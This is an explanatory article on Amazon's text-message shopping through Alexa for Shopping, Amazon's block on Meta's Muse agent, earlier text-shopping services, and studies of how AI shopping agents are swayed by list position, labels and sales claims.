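# Amazon's text-message shopping with Alexa for Shopping, and its block on Meta's Muse

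## What are Alexa for Shopping and Muse?

Alexa for Shopping is the AI shopping agent in Amazon's own store. Muse is Meta's general-purpose AI agent, which can shop on websites for its user. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on Amazon.com on 20 September 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). On 6 November, Amazon began letting customers search for and buy products by texting Alexa for Shopping. Only a small group of invited US customers could do so at first (Reuters, 2026, *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa*), with millions more due to get access within weeks (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*).

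Amazon launched text-message shopping 47 days after it blocked Muse. Reuters mentioned both events in one short report but did not say that either led to the other.

### AI agents and shopping agents

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to answer questions and take actions for a person. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to interpret requests in ordinary words and write replies. It can only produce text by itself, so the agent's maker connects it to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a shopping cart. The model chooses a step, a tool carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the agent needs the person's approval.

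Ortutay (2026), in the Associated Press article *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, used email to explain how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot helps a person draft a message, while an agent could in theory read a colleague's message, work out a suitable answer and send it without step-by-step instructions.

A shopping agent is an AI agent that can carry out the steps of buying something. Suppose a parent wants a laptop for a student. A search box lists the catalogue items that match the words the parent types, and the parent does everything else. A chatbot that only recommends can take a looser request ("something light, for essays, not too expensive"), compare a few models and explain the differences, but the parent still has to open the product page and pay. A shopping agent can put the chosen laptop in the cart, track its price for three weeks,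 or place the order.

How much an agent does alone varies even within one product. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* describes two features of Alexa for Shopping, only one of which completes the purchase. Scheduled Actions can add items to a cart at set times, and the customer reviews the cart before paying. Auto-buy purchases an item once its price reaches a target. The customer agrees to that purchase when setting the target, which may be weeks before the item is bought.

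In September, Kitson (2026) noted in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* that consumers mainly use AI agents to research products and then decide for themselves what to buy.

### From Rufus to Alexa for Shopping

Amazon's first shopping assistant of this kind was Rufus, a chatbot backed by the company's product catalogue. Amazon released a test version in February 2024 and opened it to all US customers on 12 July 2024, shortly before Prime Day, its annual sale, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Rufus summarised product reviews and suggested purchases, and customers had to click a blue and orange icon to reach it, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026).

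Amazon then added features that let Rufus act for customers. Amazon later wrote that Rufus could put items in the cart for the customer to review, and that customers could ask what shopping information it held about them and correct it. By May 2026, Amazon listed price alerts and auto-buy among the features customers already used regularly. So Rufus had become a shopping agent, at least in part, before Amazon retired the name.

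Amazon says more than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that Rufus's monthly active users had risen more than 115% in a year and engagement nearly 400%, according to the technology news site GeekWire. These figures do not measure how many customers let the assistant do more than answer questions.

The other half of the merger was Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers. In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version rebuilt on language models. People use it to answer questions, run smart-home devices, keep track of family events and make reservations. According to PPC Land, Amazon extended it to four new Echo devices with chips designed for Alexa+ in September 2025, then to Samsung televisions and BMW cars in January 2026.

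Amazon therefore had one assistant with the customer's shopping history and another with the customer's household conversations, and the two did not share memory. Rajiv Mehta, the Amazon vice president in charge of conversational shopping, told GeekWire that customers would start a shopping "mission" in one place and have to start again in the other. According to GeekWire, Amazon also wanted to keep both the research and the purchase on its own platforms, as shoppers were increasingly asking ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for advice. These explanations are compatible, since a customer who has to explain everything again in the Amazon app has less reason to ask there rather than in ChatGPT.

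On 13 May 2026 Amazon merged the two as Alexa for Shopping. The trade publication Chain Store Age reported that Rufus stopped being a separate feature of the app, though its technology still runs parts of the service. The more visible change is that Alexa for Shopping can answer in the main search bar by default, whereas Rufus sat behind an icon. A customer can type "When did I last order AA batteries?" in the search bar, and the search system recognises it as a question.

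The launch also brought side-by-side comparisons, buying guides and a full year of price history, up from 30 and 90 days. Scheduled Actions can combine several conditions. In one of Amazon's examples, the assistant adds a sunscreen to the cart if the price falls to $10 and the customer has not bought it in the past two months. The software must check both the current price and the customer's order history, which a plain price alert does not do.

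### Who can use it, and what it draws on

Any US customer with an Amazon account can use Alexa for Shopping for free, without a Prime membership or an Echo device. It runs in the Amazon Shopping app, on Amazon.com and on the Echo Show, a speaker with a screen. The full store came first to Alexa+ customers with the newest Echo Show 15 and 21. According to Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping*, the version in the store handles only shopping, and a customer who asks it to set a timer or turn on the lights may be sent to the Alexa app or Alexa.com.

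Alexa for Shopping bases its recommendations on three main kinds of customer information. It uses customers' orders, browsing and shopping lists from the store, and what they have said about themselves, such as their family members, pets, interests and dietary needs. It also uses conversations they have had with Alexa elsewhere, since Alexa keeps context for each profile across the store, Echo devices, the Alexa app and website, Fire tablets and Fire TV.

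Amazon gives two examples of this sharing. In one, a customer researches detergent for a Bosch dishwasher on an Echo Show. When the machine later stops, the customer types the error code into the shopping app. Alexa for Shopping, which already has the dishwasher's make on record, identifies a drying fault and suggests fixes to try before calling a technician. In the other, a family discusses a science-fair volcano with Alexa at home, and the next day the app can list the supplies without the family explaining the project again. Browsing and purchases on Amazon also shape what Alexa offers on other devices.

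Axios pointed out that the convenience depends on Amazon keeping these records. Customers can review and manage their interactions on a privacy page and ask the assistant what it has stored about them. If customers do not want information used in the ways Amazon's privacy notice describes, the company advises them, "do not share it with Alexa."

### Muse

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, twelve days before Amazon blocked it. Muse is currently available only in the United States, to people aged 18 and over. They can message it through its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp, much as they would another person. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as an agent for everyday life that can send an email, book travel, fill in forms, negotiate a bill, or turn a long-term goal into a plan and work through it. Most of what people need from it is free, and heavier users can pay for a subscription.

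Each user's Muse runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud, with its own browser. It can therefore keep working after the user closes the app, and contact the user when something changes or when it needs approval, such as before a purchase. Users can name their agent and choose how it writes to them, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Shopping is only one of Muse's many uses, and Amazon is only one of many shops. Muse might turn a recipe that a user saved on Instagram into a grocery list that takes account of a dinner guest's dietary restrictions, which the user mentioned once.

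### A retailer's own agent and an outside agent

Both products hold conversations, remember preferences and can complete a purchase. On Amazon.com, Alexa for Shopping is the retailer's own agent, while Muse is an outside agent, meaning an AI agent made by a company other than the retailer whose site it uses. Amazon does not allow outside agents to enter its store or buy from it, and it blocks them, as Kitson reported.

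The term describes an agent's relation to a site, so it can apply to the same software on one site and not on another. Alexa for Shopping includes Buy For Me, a feature that completes purchases on other merchants' websites with the customer's address and card. Amazon's agent is the outside one on those websites. Some retailers told The Information, a technology publication, that they thought Amazon was using automated programs to collect their product listings, and that shoppers sometimes saw out-of-date details as a result. Amazon replied that Buy For Me is an experiment meant to help sellers reach new customers, and that retailers can opt out at any time.

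An outside agent can use an online shop in two ways. The retailer can agree to a connection. Google, for example, lets people buy from Walmart and Wayfair inside a chat with its assistant. Or the agent can click through the ordinary website as a person would, which doesn't require the retailer's agreement. The Information found that developers had high hopes for this second route when OpenAI and Google released agents that could operate a browser, but that many websites treated the agents as bots and blocked them. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet web browser has a built-in agent, is about this second route.

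A retailer's own agent has the shopper's order history and direct access to the catalogue, while an outside agent can compare prices at several shops and may hold context from the rest of the user's life. GeekWire interprets Amazon's approach as a bet that customers will care more about personalisation than about comparison across retailers. In support of that approach, Jassy has likened outside agents to search engines in the early days of online shopping. He argued that the agents lack a customer's shopping history and often get prices and product details wrong.

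Tests can settle the point about accuracy. The point about history is weaker than it looks, because the retailer is partly responsible for the gap. An agent that can sign in to a customer's account could read the past orders there unless the retailer blocks it.

### Timeline

- 4 November 2025: Amazon sues Perplexity to stop Comet from making purchases on Amazon.com for its users. The complaint accuses Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet is shopping on a real person's behalf, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).
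- 9 March 2026: A federal judge grants Amazon a preliminary injunction, a court order that restrains one side while the case is still being decided. Perplexity must for now stop using Comet to buy from Amazon, as Bloomberg's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) sets out.
- 17 March 2026: The order was to take effect on this day, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, puts it on hold, according to Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).
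- 13 May 2026: Amazon launches Alexa for Shopping.
- 4 August 2026: The Ninth Circuit overturns the injunction. It holds that Amazon is unlikely to succeed on its claims under federal and Californian computer-access law, as the lawyers Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) explain.
- 8 September 2026: Meta launches Muse.
- 10 September 2026: The Ninth Circuit leaves its August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).
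- 20 September 2026: Amazon blocks Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency, after asking Meta to remove Amazon.com from the agent's reach.
- 21 September 2026: Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports an amended complaint in which Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.
- 6 November 2026: Amazon opens Alexa for Shopping to text messages for invited US customers. The Perplexity case is still under way.
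- 17 November 2026: On the bargain-hunting forum Slickdeals, the user sarcasmogratis (2026), in *Alexa Shopping via Text Offer*, posts an Amazon promotion that takes $5 off a customer's first order by text. The post does not establish whether Amazon had by then opened the feature beyond its invited group.

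## How does shopping by text work, and how does it differ from earlier attempts?

Customers Amazon has invited can shop by texting a contact named "Alexa Shopping". They write what the household needs, and the agent replies with suggestions. It can then place the order and text delivery updates. Alexa for Shopping could already do nearly all of this in the Amazon app, and texting is a new way to reach it. Amazon and Walmart had both tried shopping by text before.

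### Joining

Amazon texts an invitation to customers it has picked. Customers who accept the terms and link a phone number can then text the new contact, according to Rijo's account of the 6 November announcement.

Linking the phone number to an Amazon account is probably important because a text includes little else to identify the sender. With that link, the agent can use the account's past orders, delivery address and payment card. This is an inference, but it is hard to see how the agent could reorder or pay otherwise.

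Alexa also uses the same memory for texts as for the app, the website and Alexa devices, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Adds Text Ordering to Alexa for Shopping in U.S. Rollout* (2026). A shopper could ask for tents by text, then open the app later to read the reviews.

### One message, three errands

Amazon's example is a single text in which a customer says that the dog food has run out, a sister needs a birthday gift and paper towels are low. The remarks about dog food and paper towels only describe household supplies, so the language model has to infer that the customer wants to buy more.

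Amazon says the agent then works on all three errands and sends suggestions as it finds them, so paper towel suggestions may well come before any gift ideas.

How the agent chooses its suggestions has to be inferred. For the dog food and the paper towels, the obvious method is to look up what the customer bought last time. The agent can already search past orders and add items from them to the cart in the app, according to Amazon's list of the assistant's features, updated on 29 October 2026. The gift is harder because past orders help less and the message gives no age, taste or budget. The agent might use what the customer has told Alexa about the family, or text back a question.

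Schock (2026) reports in *Amazon*, an article for a German smart-home site, that Amazon says the agent reorders products only after the customer consents. If the agent treats the dog food and paper towels as reorders, it should therefore wait for a reply before buying them. It would presumably wait before buying the gift too, since few people would want an agent to choose and buy a present they had not seen. This is a guess, though, because the rule Schock reports is about reorders.

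It is also unclear what counts as consent in a text conversation. In the app, each product has its own button, but in a thread with three sets of suggestions, the agent has to match a reply like "yes, the second one" to the right set. A careful design would repeat the item and the price before charging the customer, which would add a message to each purchase.

Amazon has documented that the agent can complete the purchase itself and send delivery updates by text. The agent probably charges the account's default payment method, as it does for auto-buy in the app, and sends the order to a saved address, but these two details are inferences.

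### What customers can ask for

Amazon's announcement gives twelve categories of request, each with an example written the way a customer might type it.

The simplest requests end without a purchase. Customers can ask the agent to find and compare products, or send a photo and ask for something similar. In the app, for example, they can upload a picture of a dress and ask for the same silhouette for under $100. They can also ask for an item's price history to check whether a "deal" is cheaper than last month's price and to choose a realistic target for a price alert.

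Customers can ask for more of the same coffee, but the app also accepts looser requests. In one of Amazon's examples, a customer asks it to reorder everything the family used to make pumpkin pie, and the agent has to work out which past purchases went into the pie. If a product is unavailable, the agent suggests an alternative.

A customer can set up a weekly grocery order by text, or photograph a recipe and have the agent put the ingredients in a cart. The agent has to turn the recipe's quantities into products, such as a bottle of maple syrup when the recipe calls for two tablespoons, and it can't see whether the customer already has a bottle at home. In Amazon's other grocery example, a customer asks for eggs, bacon, pancake mix and maple syrup within 30 minutes. Amazon sells thousands of groceries and essentials with 30-minute delivery, but the request only works if the service covers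 the customer's address.

The text service also includes Shop Direct, a feature that displays products Amazon does not sell (James, 2026, *Amazon debuts text-to-shop AI agent feature*). In the app, customers can tap through to the other shop and pay there or, for some products, have Amazon place the order through Buy For Me.

Very few of these features are new. By late October, Amazon already listed price history, price alerts, auto-buy, reordering, photo search, scheduled shopping and products from other shops among the app's features. The list didn't include reading a photo of a recipe, but it did include reading a photo of a handwritten shopping list, which is similar. The app could also handle more than 100 everyday tasks, such as skipping a subscription delivery, tracking a refund or checking a gift card balance. It is unclear how many of those also work by text.

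Shopping by text changes where the conversation happens. Amazon's Rajiv Mehta said customers often write down what they need as soon as they think of it, in notes, messages and group chats. Texting doesn't save much time on any one purchase, because opening an app takes only a few seconds. But someone who notices that the dish soap is low may not open a shopping app, and may forget the soap by evening. If Mehta is right about the habit, texting would mostly lead to purchases that customers would otherwise forget to make.

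A text has room for only a few products, while a page of search results can display dozens. Rijo points out that the products Amazon's system mentions will therefore get almost all of the customer's attention, and that Amazon has not explained how advertising will fit in.

### Which purchases need approval each time

The customer makes the final decision on most requests. Auto-buy is the main exception, because the customer agrees to the purchase in advance. Subscribe & Save, Amazon's older programme of repeat deliveries, also works by standing instruction, which customers can now change by asking the agent in the app.

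| Request | What happens without further input | When the customer agrees to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder | The agent finds the earlier product or an alternative | Each time |
| First-time purchase | The agent searches and suggests products | Probably each time |
| Scheduled Action | The agent researches products, then fills the cart or sends a notification | Each time, at checkout |
| Price alert | The agent checks the price and notifies the customer | Each time |
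| Auto-buy | The agent checks the price and buys at the target | Once, when setting the target |
| Subscribe & Save | Amazon sends the product at regular intervals | Once, when subscribing |

A Scheduled Action carries out a shopping task without making the payment. The customer describes the task, such as adding healthy children's snacks to the cart every month, and sets it to run once or on a schedule. When Amazon launched the assistant in May, it explained that customers can create a Scheduled Action in the app by asking for one or by tapping the plus sign beside the message bar.

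It is less clear how the weekly grocery order works. It may run on Scheduled Actions, in which case the customer would approve a full cart each week, or it may work more like a subscription, with groceries arriving unless the customer stops them. Weekly approval seems more likely given how the app works, but customers may want to check before relying on it.

To use auto-buy, a customer might write, "Purchase this t-shirt when it's $15 or less." The agent then checks the price regularly and buys the shirt with the default payment method when it falls to $15 or below. A customer who would rather decide at that point can set an alert for the same price instead.

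Amazon also accepts percentages, as in a request to buy headphones once they are 30% off. Amazon does not specify in its feature list whether the percentage applies to the list price or the current price. If the headphones have a list price of $250 but currently sell for $200, 30% off would be $175 based on the list price and $140 based on the current price. A customer can avoid this ambiguity by giving a dollar amount.

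The longer a standing instruction lasts, the more can change before it takes effect. By the time the price falls, the customer may have changed the default card or received the headphones as a present. Schock advises people to set their approvals, price limits and stored payment methods deliberately. That is sensible for any purchase by text, but it matters most for auto-buy, because the customer may get no later message in which to notice a mistake.

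### The rollout

Amazon did not say how many customers it invited first. Rijo found that Amazon's announcement described the next stage, due in the coming weeks, in three ways: a rollout "to customers across the U.S.", an expansion to "more customers", and an expansion to "millions more customers". Even millions more could leave out most of the people who use Alexa for Shopping, and Amazon gave no date for opening the service to everyone.

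Customers without an invitation can register on a waitlist page, which signs them up "to get news and offers from Amazon by text" and puts them among the first to hear when Amazon sends more invitations. Rijo notes that Amazon did not explain whether customers can join the waitlist without agreeing to receive offers.

As of early December 2026, no announcement or news report appears to have confirmed the wider release. EconoTimes still described the service as invitation-only on 9 November. The discount that sarcasmogratis posted on 17 November could be part of a wider launch, but it could equally be meant to encourage people who had already been invited to use the service.

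Amazon's usage figures don't measure shopping by text separately. The company counted more than 400 million customers of Alexa for Shopping in the twelve months to 30 September, but that period ended five weeks before the first invitations to shop by text went out. It also reported that interactions had grown 570% in a year, and told customers that use of the agentic features, which take actions, had risen more than eightfold since January. EconoTimes notes that Amazon's earnings release had no separate figure for texting.

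Amazon also left some practical questions open:

- **The messaging system.** Amazon did not specify SMS, RCS or Apple's iMessage. SMS is the oldest of these and carries only text, so phones send pictures through a companion system called MMS. RCS is a newer standard that can also carry large photos and tappable buttons, and iMessage is Apple's own service. Schock's article refers to "SMS", but Germans use that word for text messages in general. Since customers can send photos, the service must use something beyond plain SMS for at least some messages.
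- **Carrier charges.** Amazon did not explain whether standard messaging rates apply. This makes no difference to people with unlimited texts. It could matter to someone on a limited plan, because one purchase may take several messages in each direction.
- **Prime membership.** Amazon did not confirm that texting, like the app and the website, works without Prime. The Slickdeals post mentions free shipping with Prime or on orders of at least $35, which hints that customers without Prime can order by text. It is a weak hint, because people on that forum routinely describe Amazon's delivery terms in those words.

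### Earlier attempts

Amazon first tried shopping by text in 2008 with TextBuyIt. A customer texted the name of a product, chose from the matches Amazon sent back and confirmed the order. Amazon promised this would take less than a minute. In the launch statement, which the audio-equipment site ecoustics published, the Amazon executive Howard Gefen described someone leaving a concert and wanting the artist's CD, or hearing about a good book from a friend at dinner. Mehta made much the same pitch 18 years later, that people think of things to buy when they are away from a shop but have a phone with them.

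TextBuyIt had no membership fee, though many phone plans at the time charged for each text. Its main limitation was that customers had to know what to ask for. Gefen's examples, a CD and a book, avoid this problem because both have titles. "Something for my sister's birthday" would have been useless as a search term, but a language model can work with a request like that.

TextBuyIt, however, probably faded because Amazon's iPhone app left little reason to shop by text. Apple opened its App Store a few months after TextBuyIt launched, and by the end of that year Amazon had an app with pictures, reviews and a button to buy. AI doesn't remove that competition, because Amazon's app is now on the same phone as the text thread and contains the same agent.

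Walmart's Jetblack, which ran from 2018 to 2020, let members in New York text the kind of loose requests that TextBuyIt could not handle. Members paid $50 a month. Employees worked alongside Jetblack's software to interpret messages and choose products, and couriers delivered the goods to members' homes.

Walmart's Jetblack could already handle the sort of message that Amazon now advertises, but it lost too much money to continue. The Wall Street Journal reported that Walmart was losing about $15,000 a year on each member, who paid $600 a year. To break even without cutting costs, Walmart would have had to charge each member about $1,300 a month.

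AI removes part of that cost because a language model can read the messages and suggest products without a person handling each request. This makes it possible to offer the service to millions of people for free. Delivery and returns still cost money, but Amazon avoids most of that expense by sending text orders through its existing warehouses and delivery network, on what look like its usual shipping terms. A company with a language model but no warehouses would still face much of Jetblack's cost problem.

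Walmart tried again in 2022 with Text to Shop, which James cites as a reason not to call Amazon the first. This version dropped the monthly fee and the personal service, and let customers order from Walmart's ordinary range through their existing accounts. That makes it the closest precedent for Amazon's service, but it also has the thinnest public record. There seem to be no published figures on how many people used it, so it is hard to tell whether shoppers wanted to order by text once it cost nothing extra.

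Alexa's history gives some reason to doubt that people will shop with it. In 2018, only 2% of people with Alexa devices had used them to buy something by voice, according to a report by The Information cited in Modern Retail's *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent*. In the same article, the e-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas calls the new version a second chance for Alexa to become a real shopping assistant.

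The chances of shopping by text succeeding depend on why so few people bought by voice. A language model should help a great deal if the old Alexa misunderstood too much, but better understanding won't be enough if people dislike buying things they can't see. Texting has an advantage over voice because a message stays on the screen and can include a picture or a link. The size of that advantage depends partly on the messaging system, which Amazon has not named. The agent could use RCS to send a row of product photos with buttons beneath them, whereas plain SMS would give a customer little more than names, prices and links, about what TextBuyIt sent in 2008.

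## How well do AI agents choose products?

AI agents usually follow a clear instruction such as a budget or a brand. They are less dependable when several products fit a text like "we're out of paper towels", because the order of the list, a badge or the name of the shop can sway the choice. No one outside Amazon appears to have published a test of how Alexa for Shopping chooses products when people shop by text, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on the kinds of language model that shopping agents use.

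### Why a short list matters

A text holds only a few products, so the agent leaves out nearly every other one, and the customer has to send another message to see more. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) describes how, in Alexa's older voice shopping, the speaker presented just one product, often explaining that it was "Amazon's Choice" or "a top result", and added it to the cart by default.

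Some evidence suggests that people act on the product an assistant names. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) matched people's conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and other assistants to their later browsing at twenty large retailers. Shoppers viewed a product from the assistant's answer on 44% of the days when they opened a product page at the store the assistant had named. When the researchers swapped in a similar answer given to someone else, the figure fell to 1.5%.

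Only about 2 in 100 answers led to a visit to the named product within a day. Shoppers who visited a store kept browsing, a step that a customer who agrees to a purchase by text skips. Iannelli and Ai work at a marketing-technology firm, did not disclose the size of their panel, and could see visits but not purchases.

A short list can also mislead shoppers even when the agent ranks it correctly. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, show this with a mathematical model of shoppers who give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out more. Suppose, using invented figures, that a shopper used to compare a $100 blender with a flimsy one and bought the $100 model. An assistant now lists the same blender first, at $90, beside a decent one at $60. The price gap stands out more in this pair, so the shopper switches, paying $40 less than before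 but giving up quality worth $50 to them. An agent that picks the product itself avoids this distortion, although sellers may change their prices in response. The result is theoretical, and nobody has measured how often this happens.

### The mock-shop experiment

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed experiment on agents' choices, described in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. They built a mock online shop using eight real Amazon listings in each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and displayed each set in two rows of four. An AI agent looked at the page and chose one product for "a typical person".

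The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each category and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. This let them separate the effect of a label or position from the appeal of the product itself. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and far stronger models have appeared since.

In separate tests with one right answer, these models almost never broke an instruction about budget, colour or brand. They did worse at noticing small advantages unprompted. When several products were identical except for a slight difference in price, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest about 9% of the time. When one product's rating was 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 passed it over in 28.7% of trials.

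The main experiment measured how much each detail affected the agent's choice. The table shows these effects for a product that the agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

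"Overall Pick" is the retailer's endorsement, so a retailer can influence an outside agent's choice without controlling the agent. The small penalty for "Sponsored" reflects only the label, so a seller who pays for a better position may still gain more from the position than it loses from the label.

A product's position on the page had a large effect on how often the agents picked it. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right. Claude Sonnet 4 picked a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner.

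Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. Telling the agents that the customer was price sensitive made price affect their choices much more, and the "Overall Pick" label lost nearly all its effect on those two models. A customer who texts "the cheapest one that fits" may therefore get a more predictable result than one who texts "a good one".

Allouah and colleagues also found that a model update alone could change the results. Google's preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top. The figures may therefore not hold for the next release of the same model.

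### A worked example with three products

Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain ranked list instead of a web page. The list is probably closer to what an agent receives from a shop's search system before it writes a text message, and the position effects they measured with it suit a worked example.

Suppose a customer texts "dog food, you choose", and the search returns three bags that are identical in price, rating and reviews. The agent has to pick one. The researchers' statistical model gives each place in the list a score, *b*, and the chance of picking the first bag is:

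e^b₁ / (e^b₁ + e^b₂ + e^b₃)

For Claude Sonnet 4, the scores for the first three places are 2.010, 1.370 and 1.357. Raising *e* to those powers gives weights of about 7.5, 3.9 and 3.9, so the first bag's share is 7.5 divided by 15.3, or 49%. Without a position effect it would be 33%. The same calculation for all three models gives:

| Place in the list | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
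|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 54% | 31% |
| Second | 26% | 21% | 27% |
| Third | 25% | 25% | 41% |

If the first bag costs $50, the second has to cost about $39 before Claude Sonnet 4 picks it as often. Telling the model that the customer is price sensitive and that it should ignore position raises that price to $47.

These numbers are rough. The researchers estimated the scores on lists of eight, and the calculation assumes that removing five products doesn't change the relative odds of choosing each of the other three. The Gemini 2.5 Flash column is based on far fewer trials, so its differences could be partly due to chance.

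The example also covers only the case where the agent picks the bag. If the agent texts the customer all three options, the choice depends on the customer's own habits, which may be no better. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that people showed a stronger position bias than most of the AI models in a song-choice test.

### When the sellers have agents too

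In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents represented businesses as well as customers. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid for one. The models included GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5.

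Unlike the mock shop's main experiment, this design has a clear right answer. A purchase counts only if it meets every requirement, and the best purchase is the cheapest one that does. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave them the three best-matching businesses, but the agents did worse when they had to search for themselves.

When the number of search results rose from three to one hundred, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its score probably understates what it could do. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that an agent's main strength is sifting through far more products than a person would. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

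The two studies seem to disagree about how much position in a list matters. Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses and found that GPT-4.1 chose among them almost evenly, whereas the worked example above gives the first place 54%. The likely reason is that agents in the simulated market used the list only to decide whom to contact. They bought later, when offers arrived, and accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, typically 10 to 30 times as often as the third.

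That bias should matter less inside Amazon's store, where the agent can look up products without waiting for sellers to reply. It could matter more for an outside agent that contacts several shops, because the first shop to reply might win the order over a cheaper one.

### Results from 2026

No one appears to have rerun the mock-shop experiment on the latest models, but several 2026 studies test some of the same behavior. They suggest that some newer models are much less influenced by an option's position, while others have not improved much. In two of the tests in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), changing the position moved Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by no more than two percentage points. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), which is not about shopping, asked models to choose between two possible improvements to an AI system. Swapping the order reversed GPT-5.6-Terra's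 choice for 18.8% of the pairs and Claude Sonnet 5's for 46.2%. Those pairs had no right answer, so reversals are easier to produce than in a choice between a good product and a bad one.

Sales claims still make newer models less accurate at choosing products. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* found that a line such as "Sold 50k+ units" cut the accuracy of the models in its shopping test by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points.

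In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how claims in product descriptions affect AI agents' choices, mostly with older models. They showed agents two matched products, added a sentence to one product's description, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. A claim that the product was a best-seller with over 10,000 customers offset a price increase of 12.9% for GPT-4o, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones, and 1.8% for Claude Sonnet.

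Measured the same way, being listed first was worth a discount of no more than 3.2% for the models whose choices depended strongly on price, far below the 22% in the dog food example. A price difference is hard to miss between two nearly identical products, so the effect of position is probably at its weakest in this test. For Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, being listed first was worth a discount of more than 80%, mainly because price had so little effect on its choices. It picked the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the price gap was 10%.

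These two models are relevant because Amazon says its shopping assistant uses Claude Sonnet, Amazon's Nova models and a custom-built model. It is unclear which of them ranks products, and Nova Micro may not be involved. The results are a reason to test Alexa for Shopping, but they don't show how well it chooses products.

Agents that compare several shops can also favour particular shops. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models search the live web for products, hotels and academic papers. Among items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same place in the results, all 12 models favoured products from Walmart, and 11 leaned towards Amazon.

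This preference could override the customer's request. The researchers looked at pairs in which an item from a favoured site met one fewer requirement than an item from a disfavoured site. When an agent chose only one of the two, it chose the worse item 68% of the time in the median case. When the worse item came from the disfavoured site instead, the figure was 2%. Hiding the site names weakened the preference. An outside agent such as Muse would be less useful for comparing shops if it tended to trust familiar ones.

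### Good advice is harder to measure than obedience

*CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder requests. Its 169 cases are based on real shopping needs, and each includes a dated conversation and a set of product records. In some cases the need had expired, such as a gift for a date that had passed, and in others the customer had left out something important. The researchers scored the replies against 1,328 criteria, most of them in two groups. "Core" criteria cover what any acceptable reply must do, such as respecting the requirements and not inventing product facts. "Excellence" criteria cover further help, such as explaining which of two products to buy if the customer's plans change.

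GPT-6.1-Sol met 95.9% of the core criteria but only 29.6% of the excellence criteria. Claude Opus 5 had the highest excellence score, at 39.8%, and met 89.0% of the core criteria. A plain reply can still name a suitable product, so a low excellence score does not mean that most purchases would be bad. The errors on core criteria were more worrying. Most often, models made claims that the product records did not support or promised without good grounds that a product would suit the customer. Text messages have little room for the evidence that would reveal these errors.

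Agents can also overlook valid products when searching a large catalogue. *MMShopBench* (2026), which uses real shopping logs and a test catalogue of 100,000 products, found that this happened at the selection step.

These scores don't settle what counts as a good choice. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) defines good advice as a recommendation that meets the firm requirements, rests on accurate facts and makes a defensible trade-off among the remaining preferences. Even the firm requirements were hard to check. The researchers examined 3,129 car recommendations for requests that specified a type of transmission or drivetrain. They could reach a clear verdict on only 390, and confirmed 34 violations, none of them by GPT-5 or Claude Opus.

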